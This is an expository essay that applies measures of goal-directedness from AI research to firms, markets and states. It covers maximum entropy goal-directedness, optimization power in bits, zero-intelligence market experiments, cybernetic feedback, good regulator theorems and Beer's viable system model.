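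The firm that always uses country A scores 0, even though "same as last year" predicts it perfectly. This is reassuring, but it depends on the cheaper country changing over time. If country A had been cheaper throughout, a firm that stayed there out of inertia would score 0.69.

### What the score depends on

The minimum MEG is zero, and the maximum is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. For ten yearly choices between two countries, the maximum is 6.9, and our firm would score 1.9. If there were eight countries and only the cheapest counted as success, a firm that found it 80% of the time would score 1.19 a year out of a possible 2.08. The score is higher because choosing the best of eight is stronger evidence of a goal than choosing the better of two. The maximum also grows with the number of decisions, so we can't directly compare the raw scores of a firm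 that makes ten decisions a year and one that makes a thousand.

The units of the utility function don't matter, because if we double every utility, the best β halves and the model's predictions stay the same. They would matter in a simpler method that fixed β at 1. The firm that always picks the lower tax would then get a log score of −0.13, but doubling the utilities to +2 and −2 would change its score to −0.018.

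A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. If a treaty made the firm pay the same tax wherever it booked its profit, every way of choosing a location would have the same average utility. The most random of these is to choose every location with equal probability, so the goal-seeking model would be identical to the baseline.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares in which an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. An optimal agent scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal, but 16.8 when three did, because more ways of moving would then have succeeded. An institution with an easy goal would score low for the same reason. In a boom when almost any plan makes money, a firm that wanted only to avoid a loss would score close to zero, no matter how much it wanted to avoid one.

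Random mistakes also lowered the score. An agent that moved at random one time in ten scored only 2.4 with respect to the grid's actual rewards. When the computer searched for the utility function that best explained the same behaviour, it found one with a score of 26.1. The gap is probably because MEG's models make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues' agents make mistakes at the same rate however serious they are. MEG's assumption probably suits a company better, since a board usually examines a £50 million purchase more closely than a small one.

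### What a researcher would need to score a real institution

None of these papers contains a score for a real firm, market or state. To compute one with MEG, a researcher would need

- a list of decisions, with the options available each time and what the institution knew when it chose,
- a candidate goal that concerns outcomes,
- a model of what would have happened if it had chosen differently, and
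- enough decisions to rule out luck.

The goal has to concern outcomes because any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. The options also have to be defined carefully, because a researcher who records only whether a price went up or down will get a different score from one who records the price to the penny.

Modelling the alternatives is likely to be the hardest part. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG can't be computed from observational data alone, because the researcher has to be able to run other policies in the same environment. Published tax rates come close to making this possible for our firm, but most decisions have no equivalent. For example, nobody knows what the bakery would have earned from the village shop it didn't open.

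A firm that chose between two countries by tossing a coin would score 0.19 or more in about 11% of decades, so ten years of data is rather weak evidence. Few companies go much longer than that without a merger or a change of strategy.

States are harder still to measure this way. A country decides whether to join an alliance perhaps once in a generation, and the options are different each time. A central bank is a better candidate because it chooses from a short list of interest rates several times a year, publishes its forecasts, and has models of the economy that could stand in for the environment.

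Nobody makes a market's decisions, but MEG lets the researcher treat any variable as a decision. The researcher could treat the price of wheat as the decision, the harvest as the situation, and a balance between supply and demand as the goal. A price that usually balanced the two would score well, because MEG compares the goal's predictions with uniform chance, which gives every possible price the same probability. I don't think a high score would show much, because the traders' own interests predict the price equally well, and MEG doesn't compare the goal assigned to the market with them.

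Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to measure goal-directedness without specifying a goal. They generated 10,000 small decision problems, solved half of them for randomly chosen rewards, assigned random behaviour to the other half, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. A system's score is how much more probable its behaviour is in one group than in the other. The most useful feature for telling them apart was how often a system stayed where it was, which the reward-seeking systems did less. Applying this method to companies would require a large sample of firms known to have goals and another of firms known to have none, but whether firms have goals is what we are trying to find out.

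### Does the score describe the institution or the model?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against objective scores partly because goals have no natural level of detail. They ask whether a mouse wants cheese if it wants cheese and olives together but not cheese alone, and whether legal title to the cheese would satisfy it. Similarly, a firm might want a lower tax bill only if no newspaper reports it, or might be content with a low bill that the authorities could later reopen. If no newspaper covers the firm's taxes during the years we study, MEG can't distinguish the first desire from a simple desire to pay less.

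One of MacDermott and colleagues' own theorems adds to this difficulty. If any utility function is allowed, and a decision affects one thing only by way of another, the system scores at least as high for the nearer thing as for the more distant one. Suppose the firm's choice of where to book its profit affects dividends only through after-tax profit. Then the firm will score at least as high for after-tax profit as for dividends, even if it cares only about dividends. The theorem is useful in practice because researchers don't need to trace a decision's consequences into the distant future. But it also means that a system may score high for something it pursues only as a means.

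Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss goals that are out of reach or impossible to miss. In one example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The firm is in this position when both countries have the same tax rate. A firm that puts low tax above everything else and one that ignores tax will then both score zero. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest possible score in such a case, so it doesn't show that the goal is absent. MacDermott and colleagues accept something close to this, since they regard MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness.

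For institutions, Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest objection is the one about two mice in the same maze. Each mouse has to guess what the other will do, and rival firms and states are nearly always in the same position. Researchers can make the problem manageable with game theory, but only by assuming a good deal about what each mouse knows and which strategies it can use.

A researcher's assumption about how rivals respond can reverse the sign of the score. Suppose a bakery never cuts its prices. A cut would earn it another £20,000 a year if its rival across the street left its own prices alone, but would lose it £10,000 if the rival matched the cut. A researcher who assumes a passive rival will find that the bakery always makes the less profitable choice, and will give it a signed score of −0.69. A researcher who expects the rival to match the cut will give the same behaviour +0.69. The unsigned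 score is 0.69 in both cases, so a reader who sees only that score can't tell that the researchers disagree.

Rajcic and Søgaard consider the reply that a measure can be a useful tool even if goal-directedness is elusive in theory. They are open to this if researchers state their assumptions and use the measure only where it is suitable. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends measurement more firmly, on the grounds that measuring goal-directedness makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives.

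I think such scores are best used for comparisons. Suppose a second firm faces the same two countries as ours and picks the lower tax 60% of the time. It scores 0.02, while our firm scores 0.19. Since the variables, the goal and the baseline are the same for both, the difference must come from what the firms did. A researcher can also compare two candidate goals for one firm. These comparisons don't settle whether "lower tax" was the right level of detail, and they won't help if the two firms have rivals that react differently. But a score that depends on a model can still provide information about the firm.

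We would still not know why one firm did worse. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Everitt and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that separates what a system can do from what it is willing to do. They estimate the system's capabilities in controlled settings, then work out the best it could do with those capabilities and compare its behaviour with that.

Imagine two firms that both pick the lower tax 80% of the time. One has advisers who misread the rules one year in five. The other has excellent advisers, but its board overrules them one year in five because it would rather pay tax at home. Both firms have a MEG of 0.19, but under Everitt and colleagues' approach the first is fully committed to lowering its tax and the second isn't.

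*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares the moves of language-model agents in gridworlds with the optimal moves. The agents made a smaller share of optimal moves as the grids got bigger and had more obstacles. The goal stayed the same, so the most natural explanation is that the task became harder for the agents rather than that they became less goal-directed. If we compared governments with a perfect planner, those with the hardest problems would look the least goal-directed for the same reason.

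Controlled settings are easy to arrange for a language model but difficult for an institution. A company could give its tax advisers old cases with known answers, and armies already hold exercises. But a board that knows it is being tested may decide more carefully than usual, and no exercise can reproduce what a government would do if its survival were at stake.

Even for AI systems, researchers have yet to agree on the basic definitions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as still to be found. In the meantime, it points to a measure that doesn't depend on either definition, the difficulty of the tasks a system completes about half the time.

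## The view that goal-directedness is steering toward few outcomes

A measure like MEG scores each decision a system makes. Some AI researchers have instead proposed looking only at where the system ends up. On their view, a system that keeps reaching one of a few outcomes when many were possible is steering toward them. This approach is appealing for studying institutions because outsiders can usually see a company's results but rarely the alternatives it considered.

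### Optimization power in bits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, suggested a way to put a number on steering. First we rank the possible outcomes by how well they serve the candidate goal. Then we find the share of outcomes at least as good as the one the system reached, weighting each outcome by how probable it would be if nothing were steering. The optimization power, in bits, is

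−log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached).

Suppose a firm could adopt any of 1,024 legal structures, all equally probable if it ignored taxes, and it has the one with the sixteenth-lowest tax bill. Sixteen of the 1,024 structures, or 1/64, do at least as well, so the firm shows 6 bits of optimization. Each further bit would halve that share.

Now suppose the firm's adviser had offered it only 32 structures, and two of them, including the one it chose, were at least as good as its choice. The share is then 2/32, so the firm scores 4 bits, although its conduct and tax bill are the same. If we instead rank the original 1,024 structures by how simple they are to run, and 512 are at least as simple as the chosen one, the firm scores 1 bit.

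So the measure needs a ranking and a baseline distribution, and institutions supply neither. A charter is usually too vague to rank 1,024 legal structures. The baseline is even harder to establish, since nobody knows how often a company indifferent to tax would end up with each structure. If accountants use a structure this good as their standard form, and half of all similar firms have it, our firm shows only 1 bit. Yudkowsky notices the same thing in how people judge machines. They take a base level of intelligence for granted, so they give a machine little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if random search would almost never find it.

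A firm can also score bits by luck. If it picked one of the 1,024 structures at random, it would average about 1.4 bits, and it would get 6 or more once in 64 draws. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that a good result can even be evidence against an optimizer. If every firm that tried to minimize tax would find the best structure, which scores 10 bits, then a firm with 6 bits is probably pursuing something else. Another commenter asked how optimization power differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. A rich company with excellent tax lawyers may well score more bits than a poor one equally intent on a low tax bill.

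Yudkowsky doesn't think a high score is enough by itself. A coin that lands heads thirty times in a row scores 30 bits if we rank outcomes by the number of heads, but "it always lands heads" is a better description than "it wants to land heads". He thinks it is worth talking about optimization when we can't predict a system's intermediate steps but can predict a narrow final outcome. He accepts that nobody will be able to calculate the exact score for the vast majority of real problems.

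### Steering without an agent

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations, its *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. This definition needs no preference ranking and no estimate of what would have happened by chance.

Flint imagines sealing a building crew in a chamber with food, materials, a blueprint and a reason to do the work. The contents tend to turn into a house. If somebody removes a few walls at night, the crew rebuilds them the next day. Moving billiard balls also come to rest eventually, but nudging one changes where they stop. They have no target that they reach despite disturbances, so they are not an optimizing system.

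The definition applies to the whole chamber, so it needs no agent. Flint doesn't require us to separate the part that steers from the part being steered, and often we can't. A tree grows toward its full size and will sprout again from a stump, but no single part directs this growth. Its DNA depends on the rest of the cell, which depends on the roots and leaves. Flint compares asking which part does the optimizing to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

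A ball in a valley therefore counts as an optimizing system too, though a weak one. If we add a robot built to get the ball to the bottom, the ball will get there even if a barrier is in the way. Flint treats the difference as one of degree. A system is more robust if it can withstand more kinds of disturbance, and larger ones.

By this standard the bakery chain is fairly robust. It can lose an oven to a fire or a manager to a competitor and be selling bread at a profit again a year later. But it would leave its basin and not return if the bank called in its loans and a liquidator sold the shops.

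Flint also asks how easily a small change would give the system a new target. Changing a few memory cells can give the robot a different target, but no tiny change will make the ball roll elsewhere. The tree is in between, because a new target would have to be written into the DNA of every cell. A company resembles the robot, since a new majority shareholder could turn the bakery into a charity with a few resolutions. The wheat market has no single place to write a new target. To redirect it, someone would have to change what thousands of people want or own, or pass a law that binds them all.

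Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, doubts that the convergence belongs to the system. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so information about the starting point never disappears. When a system seems to lose this information, it has moved into something the observer doesn't count as part of the system.

Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper between two chambers of gas who lets molecules pass from right to left but never back. The molecules all end up on the left wherever they began, and an observer who looks only at the gas could describe it quite accurately as wanting to shrink. But the demon has to remember where each molecule came from. If we include its memory in the system, there are as many possible end states as starting states, so the system as a whole doesn't converge.

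Samengo similarly says that species seem to improve because we leave the organisms that failed and died out of what we call the species. Industries can create the same illusion. Nearly all the bakeries that have been on the high street for thirty years make a profit, although they started with very different ideas about bread. There is much less convergence if we include the bakeries that went bankrupt.

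She concludes that purposeful agents are constructions of the observer. Yet she also requires the observer to check that many different starting points lead to the same few ends. One successful journey, for example, isn't enough to show that a car drives itself. Once we have said what belongs to the system and which features we are tracking, whether those features converge doesn't depend on the observer.

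### Markets full of random traders

Markets are the best institutional test of steering without an agent, because economists have built small ones in the laboratory and replaced the traders. The experimenter privately tells each buyer what a unit of the good is worth to them, and each seller what a unit will cost them. Buyers earn their value minus the price, and sellers earn the price minus their cost.

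Suppose three buyers value a unit at £10, £8 and £4, and three sellers have costs of £2, £5 and £9. The group's total gain is largest, at £11, if the £10 and £8 buyers buy from the £2 and £5 sellers. At any single price between £5 and £8, only these four want to trade, which is what economists mean by competitive equilibrium. But the £4 buyer might buy from the £2 seller first. The £10 buyer can then still buy from the £5 seller, but the £8 buyer cannot trade because the only seller left needs £9. The total gain is then £7 of a possible £11, an *allocative efficiency* of 64%.

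In Edward Chamberlin's 1948 market experiment, buyers and sellers met at random and haggled in pairs. Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* reports that prices were volatile and traders realized only a fraction of the possible gains. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, ran his markets as continuous double auctions instead. Any buyer could announce a bid and any seller an asking price at any time, and everyone could see the bids, asking prices and trades. Prices soon approached the equilibrium, and gains approached the maximum. 1cademy's *Vernon Smith's Experimental Results Supporting Competitive Equilibrium* describes a market with 11 buyers and 11 sellers in which theory predicted six trades at $2. The traders knew only their own values or costs and the public offers, but by the fifth period their prices were clustered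 near $2.

Shyam Sunder found a reason to doubt that traders' cleverness and desire for money explain why markets are efficient. He came across it while teaching a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University, as he recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023). He had asked his students to write programs that would trade for them, and they wanted to compete against one of his. He and Dan Gode wrote a one-line strategy. A seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. These "zero-intelligence" traders remembered nothing and learned nothing, yet a market of twelve of them was about 99% efficient, almost the same as a market of students. Gode and Sunder assumed the result was due to a bug and spent months looking for it.

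Their 1993 experiments, reviewed in Ladley's *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (2012), compared three kinds of trader under five patterns of supply and demand. Graduate business students and random traders who avoided losses both came close to 99% efficiency. Random traders who would name any price from 1 to 200, even at a loss, did worse, and their prices never settled.

A simple case shows how an auction's rules can do so much of the work. Suppose a single unit is for sale and costs nothing to make. One buyer values it at £1, and a large crowd of others value it at *v* pounds each, where *v* is less than 1. Everybody bids at random between zero and their own value, and the highest bid wins. In a large enough crowd somebody will bid almost exactly *v*. The £1 buyer therefore wins only by bidding more than *v*, which happens with probability 1 − *v*. With probability *v* somebody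 in the crowd wins, and the group loses 1 − *v* pounds of possible gain. The expected loss is

*v*(1 − *v*),

which is largest when *v* is ½, and even then is only a quarter of a pound. If the crowd values the unit at 90p, it usually wins but little is lost. If the crowd values it at 10p, a win would be very wasteful but rarely happens.

This agrees with the 75% that Sunder gives as the minimum expected efficiency when bids are binding and higher bids have priority. The minimum rises to 81% if sellers can name prices too, and falls to 50% if the auction ends after one round. These worst cases assume an unlimited number of traders, so the simulated markets could do much better.

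Such a market can show a good deal of optimization power. If three of six sellers are to supply three of six buyers, there are 20 ways to choose the sellers and 20 ways to choose the buyers, and generally only one of the 400 combinations is the most efficient. A market that reaches it shows log₂ 400 = 8.6 bits of optimization power. Yet the traders choose their prices at random and none of them knows or cares which combination is best, so this is a clear case of steering that no one directs.

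The random traders are also a good baseline for human ones. The business students' market was much more efficient than handing out the goods by lottery, but hardly more efficient than the market of random traders, who have no strategy. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the students' intelligence from their market's efficiency.

The result is more mixed on Flint's definition. The market would still end up close to the best allocation if we shuffled the order in which the traders speak or wiped out all the outstanding bids. But it can't correct a bad trade. The experiments don't allow resale, so once the £4 buyer has a unit, the £8 buyer goes without. If the £4 buyer could sell it on for £6, both would be better off and the market would recover the lost £4. Sunder points out that resale has costs outside the laboratory, and that buyers often need to consume what they bought. Markets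 should therefore be better at correcting bad trades in goods that can be resold, such as wheat, than in services such as haircuts.

### What the random traders left out

Gjerstad and Shachat dispute two of Gode and Sunder's conclusions, the first being that prices converge. In simulations with the loss-avoiding random traders, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in later periods with human traders. The random traders' prices do drift toward the equilibrium during a period, as the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs finish trading, but the drift starts over in the next period. They ask whether anyone would say that the price of wheat had converged if one buyer paid $624 for a contract, the next $371 and a third $736, and much the same happened every day.

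The figure fell to 1.74 in a model where traders learn from past bids which offers are likely to succeed. So the rules of the auction don't produce steady prices by themselves, but they do when traders learn a little, even if those traders are far from fully rational.

Samengo's point about description applies here. A market of random traders converges if we track the total gain but not if we track the price, so anyone who says that "the market" steers has to say which quantity they mean.

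The second dispute is about the rule against losses. Gode and Sunder treated it as a budget constraint that the market imposes on traders. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that an auctioneer has a reason to stop people from bidding more money than they have, but no reason to stop them from bidding more than the good is worth to them. The auctioneer doesn't know that value, and finding it out would take interrogations and searches. Avoiding losses is something traders do themselves, and those who didn't were less efficient. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* similarly finds that the random traders act to improve their own utility, although they maximize nothing.

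The critics seem right about this, and Sunder's position is now close to theirs. He still describes the no-loss condition as almost indistinguishable from a budget constraint, but he concludes that a "weak pursuit of self-interest" may be sufficient for efficiency. Even with this correction, the market is still an example of steering without a steerer, because the traders aim only to avoid losing money and the market reaches an allocation that none of them is aiming at.

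Even this depends on the kind of market. Efficiency falls when traders operate in several linked markets and hold stocks between them. In laboratory markets for an asset that pays dividends for a fixed number of periods, human traders often push the price well above the value of the remaining dividends, and the price then crashes below that value. Ladley describes simulations of this behaviour with traders whose bids were nearly random but partly anchored. A market can therefore steer its traders to a good allocation of something they will consume and still misprice something they intend to resell. Whether demand across a whole economy maximizes any one thing is a separate problem of aggregation.

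### Bottle caps, livers and payroll departments

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), the AI researcher Daniel Filan objected to definitions that say a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be with the system missing or acting randomly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no cap would, but it isn't trying to. Without his liver, Filan would have died and earned nothing. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything his liver could do that would leave him with more money, but it would be odd to call it an optimizer of his bank balance.

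Yudkowsky can exclude the bottle cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" describes it more simply than any goal does. Filan grants this, with some unease, and relies more on the example of the liver, which is too complicated to exclude the same way. Flint excludes the cap because it only keeps the water where it already was, and spilled water doesn't return to the bottle. He declines to say whether the liver is an optimizer. The person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and he thinks it is a mistake to look for the part that does the optimizing.

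That reply is less satisfying for institutions, where we often want to know whether a part is goal-directed. The bakery's payroll department is like a person's liver. If it stopped working, the staff would leave and profits would collapse, and the department could hardly do more for profit than pay everyone correctly. The English Channel is like a bottle cap for the British state, because it has kept out armies that would otherwise have invaded.

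One remedy is to say that a system has a goal only if it can reach the goal in more than one way and switches between ways as circumstances change. Two commenters on Filan's essay proposed versions of this. One imagined a superintelligent bottle cap that would keep the water in even against people determined to get it out, which an ordinary cap can't do. The other suggested that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two options that affect that state, and tend to choose the better one.

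The Channel fails the requirement because it does the same thing whatever an invader does. If the bakery loses its biggest customer, the payroll department carries on as before, so it isn't pursuing profit. But if the bank's payment system fails on payday, the department will use another bank or write cheques, so it is pursuing the goal of paying the staff on time. The liver likewise responds to what is in the blood but doesn't respond to a cut in salary. In both cases, the requirement rules out the absurd goal and identifies a more sensible one.

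Looking for flexible means also helps with the opposite problem, which Filan raised in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Some optimizers make no difference to the outcome. Suppose the bakery's finance director works out the best legal structure for tax, but an outside adviser would have installed the same one if she had been idle. The tax bill would have been just as low without her, so comparing the outcomes with and without her doesn't show that she was optimizing. Her aim is obvious if we rule out her preferred structure and watch her look for the next best.

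The requirement still lets in some things nobody would call goal-directed. The commenter who proposed sensing and options admitted that a bubble in a liquid might qualify, if we say it could have moved in another direction. A stream is a more awkward case, because if somebody dams it, the water rises until it flows down another way. We exclude it for the same reason as the ball in the bowl.

*Selection vs Control* discusses a stricter definition, under which a system is an optimizer only if it searches through possible plans for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. This excludes the bottle cap and the stream, but it also excludes thermostats and other control processes, some of which are powerful. A board that compares legal structures in a spreadsheet, with a column for the tax due, would qualify, but the double auction would not, because nothing in it represents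 the total gain. Filan also wants a definition based on a system's inner workings, but when he later reviewed his essay, he knew of no satisfactory one.

When a port closes, grain arrives by rail. The traders' own interests explain this change, as they do the change after a drought, so the wheat market only appears to pass a test that asks just for flexible means. If the largest merchants agreed to hold back grain to keep the price high, and a regulator broke up the agreement, they might well find another way to keep the price high, using the same ingenuity they used to reroute the grain.

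## The view that institutions are control systems: feedback and the viable system model

A market of random traders can come close to the best allocation, but if the wrong buyer gets the last unit, nothing corrects the mistake. The founders of cybernetics thought that purpose consisted of correcting mistakes. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow spent part of the Second World War trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback.

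### Purpose as the correction of error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at some final condition. They admit that this is vague, and make it more precise by asking what controls the behaviour. In the cases that interest them most, the margin of error between the present state and the goal controls it. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target has a purpose in this sense, but a clock doesn't, even though its maker had one, because the clock doesn't move toward any final condition.

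"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" puts a snake's strike in a separate class from behaviour guided by feedback, because the snake gets no information about the frog once the strike has begun. A ministry similarly acts without feedback if it launches a five-year programme and looks at the results only when the money runs out. The paper also distinguishes feedback that involves prediction from feedback that doesn't. A cat chasing a mouse uses prediction when it runs toward where the mouse is going to be, and a bakery does something similar when it bakes on Friday night for Saturday's customers.

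The definition avoids the old objection that a goal lies in the future and so can't cause behaviour now, because the error that causes a correction exists before the correction does. The definition also applies to anything that can register an error and act on it. McCulloch, who took part in the early cybernetics meetings, recalled its supporters applying it to everything "from steam engines to human societies".

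### How much a controller can cancel

Suppose a cold spell would cool a room by 10 degrees if the heating did nothing, and the heating adds 9 degrees of warmth for every degree by which the room is too cold. Call the remaining error *e*. Then

*e* = 10 − 9*e*, so *e* = 10/(1 + 9) = 1.

The 9 is the *loop gain*, and in general the effect of a steady disturbance shrinks by a factor of one plus the gain. This kind of controller never removes the error completely, because it acts only while some error is left. A controller that keeps adding to its correction while any error remains can remove all of it.

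In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, the psychologist William Powers (1978) measured people's loop gain by asking practised volunteers to hold a bar of light steady on a screen with a control stick while a computer pushed the bar up and down. Their gain was typically at least 30, so they cancelled all but about 3% of the disturbance.

A high gain is dangerous when information arrives late. If the heating works from an old reading of 10 degrees too cold and adds the full 90 degrees, the room ends up 80 degrees too hot, and the next correction is worse. Powers shows that a controller working in steps should make only a fraction of its full correction at each step. With a gain of 9, the best fraction is one tenth, so the heating adds 9 degrees and reaches its final error of 1 degree immediately. With a fraction of one fifth, the temperature swings back and forth forever. Rosenblueth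 and colleagues compare such swings to those of a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. A company that hires and fires using three-month-old sales figures can behave in the same way.

Even a fast controller needs enough different responses. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called the number of distinct states a system can take its *variety*, and his law of requisite variety limits how well a regulator with a given number of responses can control outcomes. Suppose eight disturbances are equally likely, the regulator has four responses, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Each response can then produce the desired outcome for only one disturbance, so the regulator can achieve it for at most four of the eight. Across all eight disturbances, there must be at least 8/4 = 2 different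 outcomes. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of 3 and the responses can remove at most 2, which leaves at least 1 in the outcomes.

The law's assumption often does not hold for institutions. An insurance policy pays out for both a burnt oven and a flooded cellar, so one response deals with both. Institutions can also reduce the variety that reaches them. A benefits office whose form has six boxes sorts every applicant into one of six cases, which makes its job easier but may not help an applicant who fits none of them.

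### Does a good regulator need a model?

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If this were true of institutions, a central bank that kept inflation steady would have to contain a model of the economy, and we could infer part of what it believed from how well it performed.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than its title suggests. They called a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, so a heater that keeps a nursery at exactly 50°C would count as good. When two responses to the same situation are equally good, the regulator could alternate between them, but it is simpler to always use one. Its response then depends only on the system's state, and that dependence is all they mean by a model. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the result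 for the simplest optimal regulators, which must be homomorphic images of the system (simplified copies in which several of the original's states may become one). It adds that the original version assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) replaces this theorem with one that covers every good regulator. An observer first decides which joint states of the system and its surroundings count as good. For a thermostat, these might be all the states in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. The observer then looks for a set of good states that the system and its surroundings will never leave if they start in it. If such a set exists and they start in it, the system is a good regulator.

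The observer can also use the same set to assign beliefs to the system. When the system is in a given state, the observer interprets it as believing that its surroundings are in one of the states the set pairs with that state. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as new information comes in, and that the system always believes its goal is met. Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as having a model of its surroundings, even if it can't observe them fully.

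Their own example of a regulator is a doorstop, which regulates the position of a door. It has only one state, so its supposed belief, that the door is somewhere acceptable and will stay there, never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. A charity with an endowment large enough to cover its costs in any year is like the doorstop, because it stays solvent without responding to new information. A bakery that recalculates its flour order from each week's sales is a little more like the detective. So good regulation by itself doesn't show that an institution knows much about its surroundings. To judge that, we have to look at how much its supposed beliefs change with the evidence.

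*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, reaches a stronger conclusion from a stronger assumption. Any agent that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must encode a model of its world. The proof includes a procedure for recovering the model from the agent's choices. Roughly, the researcher offers the agent a choice between two goals. The agent achieves the first if some event happens at most *k* times in *n* attempts, and the second if the event happens more often. The value of *k* at which the agent switches goals reveals how probable it takes the event to be. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything and whose choices are partly random.

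This theorem doesn't apply to a thermostat, which has only one task, and a central bank with a single target may not be general enough either. A state that can run a vaccination campaign, a war and a postal service is a better candidate, but nobody can set a state thousands of artificial goals and watch where its behaviour switches.

### Beer's viable system model

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, used Ashby's ideas to design organizations. His viable system model (VSM) lists the control functions that an organization needs in order to maintain a separate existence. Beer took the functions from the human nervous system, but in *Viable System Model* he rejects the conclusion of some readers that the model was only an analogy. He says that he had found structures common to all viable systems and believed them necessary and sufficient for survival.

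The table applies the description in *A Test of the Viable System Model* (Schwaninger and Scheef, 2016) to the forty-shop bakery chain.

| Function | What it does | In the bakery chain |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Runs the basic units, each with a good deal of autonomy | Shop managers decide how much to bake and whom to put on each shift |
| System 2 | Coordinates the units and damps swings between them | A shared delivery timetable stops forty shops from ordering flour on the same morning |
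| System 3 | Manages the present operation as a whole and allocates resources | The operations director moves staff and money between shops |
| System 3* | Checks directly whether the reports from below are true | An auditor turns up unannounced and counts the stock |
| System 4 | Watches the outside world and the future | A planner studies where the county will build houses and stations |
| System 5 | Settles the organization's identity and the conflicts between Systems 3 and 4 | The board decides whether this is a bakery for towns or for commuters |

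In a small firm, one person might perform all of these functions. The model is concerned with the balance between them. If the chain's operations director has a staff of thirty and its only planner works part-time, the chain will run its existing shops well but notice too late that commuters have started working from home. Beer's remedy is to give Systems 3 and 4 comparable variety, so that the people in each can answer the other's arguments, and to have System 5 intervene if they can't agree.

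The structure repeats at each level, which Beer calls recursion. A shop is a viable system within the chain. It has its own counter and ovens to run, its own rota to prevent clashes, and a manager who thinks about next year. The chain may belong to a food group that has the same five functions. A department such as payroll isn't a viable system in this sense, because it supports the work without producing any bread.

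Ordinary reports go up one level at a time, and each level condenses them. Beer therefore added alarm signals, which he called *algedonic*, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. If customers fall ill after eating a shop's cream buns, the manager has a short time to deal with it before the alarm goes to the board, ahead of the monthly report.

Beer's largest application was Project Cybersyn in Chile. Salvador Allende's government had taken over many of the country's biggest companies, and in 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at the state development corporation, invited Beer to help manage them. The team set up a telex network between factories and Santiago, and wrote software that compared production figures with a forecast and flagged unusual changes. Under the team's plan, each factory would have a fixed time to solve a problem before the alarm went to the next level of management.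 The team also worked on a simulation of the economy and built a prototype operations room that never went into regular use.

In October 1972, truck owners went on strike. The government used the telexes to find out where goods were running short and which trucks were still available, and kept essential supplies moving with a small part of the normal fleet. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

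The government's response to the strike is a good example of feedback control, with a disturbance, a report of the shortage and a correction. It is weaker evidence for Beer's model, because it relied mostly on the telex network and the people who answered it. A government with telexes but no knowledge of the five systems might have managed as well.

### Can the viable system model fail a test?

In principle, a thriving organization that lacks one of the functions, or a failed one that had them all, would refute the claim that these functions are necessary and sufficient for survival. But most of the evidence consists of case studies. *Design for viable organizations* (Schwaninger, 2006) examines several and concludes that they corroborate the model and demonstrate its power as a diagnostic tool. However, Schwaninger and Scheef know of no published report of an unsuccessful application, which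 suggests that people don't write up their failures.

A survey at an Austrian business congress was meant to provide better evidence on the model. Managers rated how well developed each of the model's functions was in their own organization, and 261 questionnaires were usable. Greater strength in each of Systems 1, 2, 4 and 5 was associated with higher viability. A stronger System 3 was associated with slightly lower viability, and this negative relationship was statistically significant in firms with fewer than 50 people. The survey did not find that organizations with unevenly developed functions did worse, although the researchers had expected this from the model.

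Schwaninger and Scheef's survey measured organizational culture instead of survival, by having managers rate their organizations on scales such as open to closed and modest to arrogant. The same person rated both structure and culture on the same form, so a manager who was pleased with the company would tend to score both highly. The survey also missed organizations that had already failed, because they had no managers at the congress to respond.

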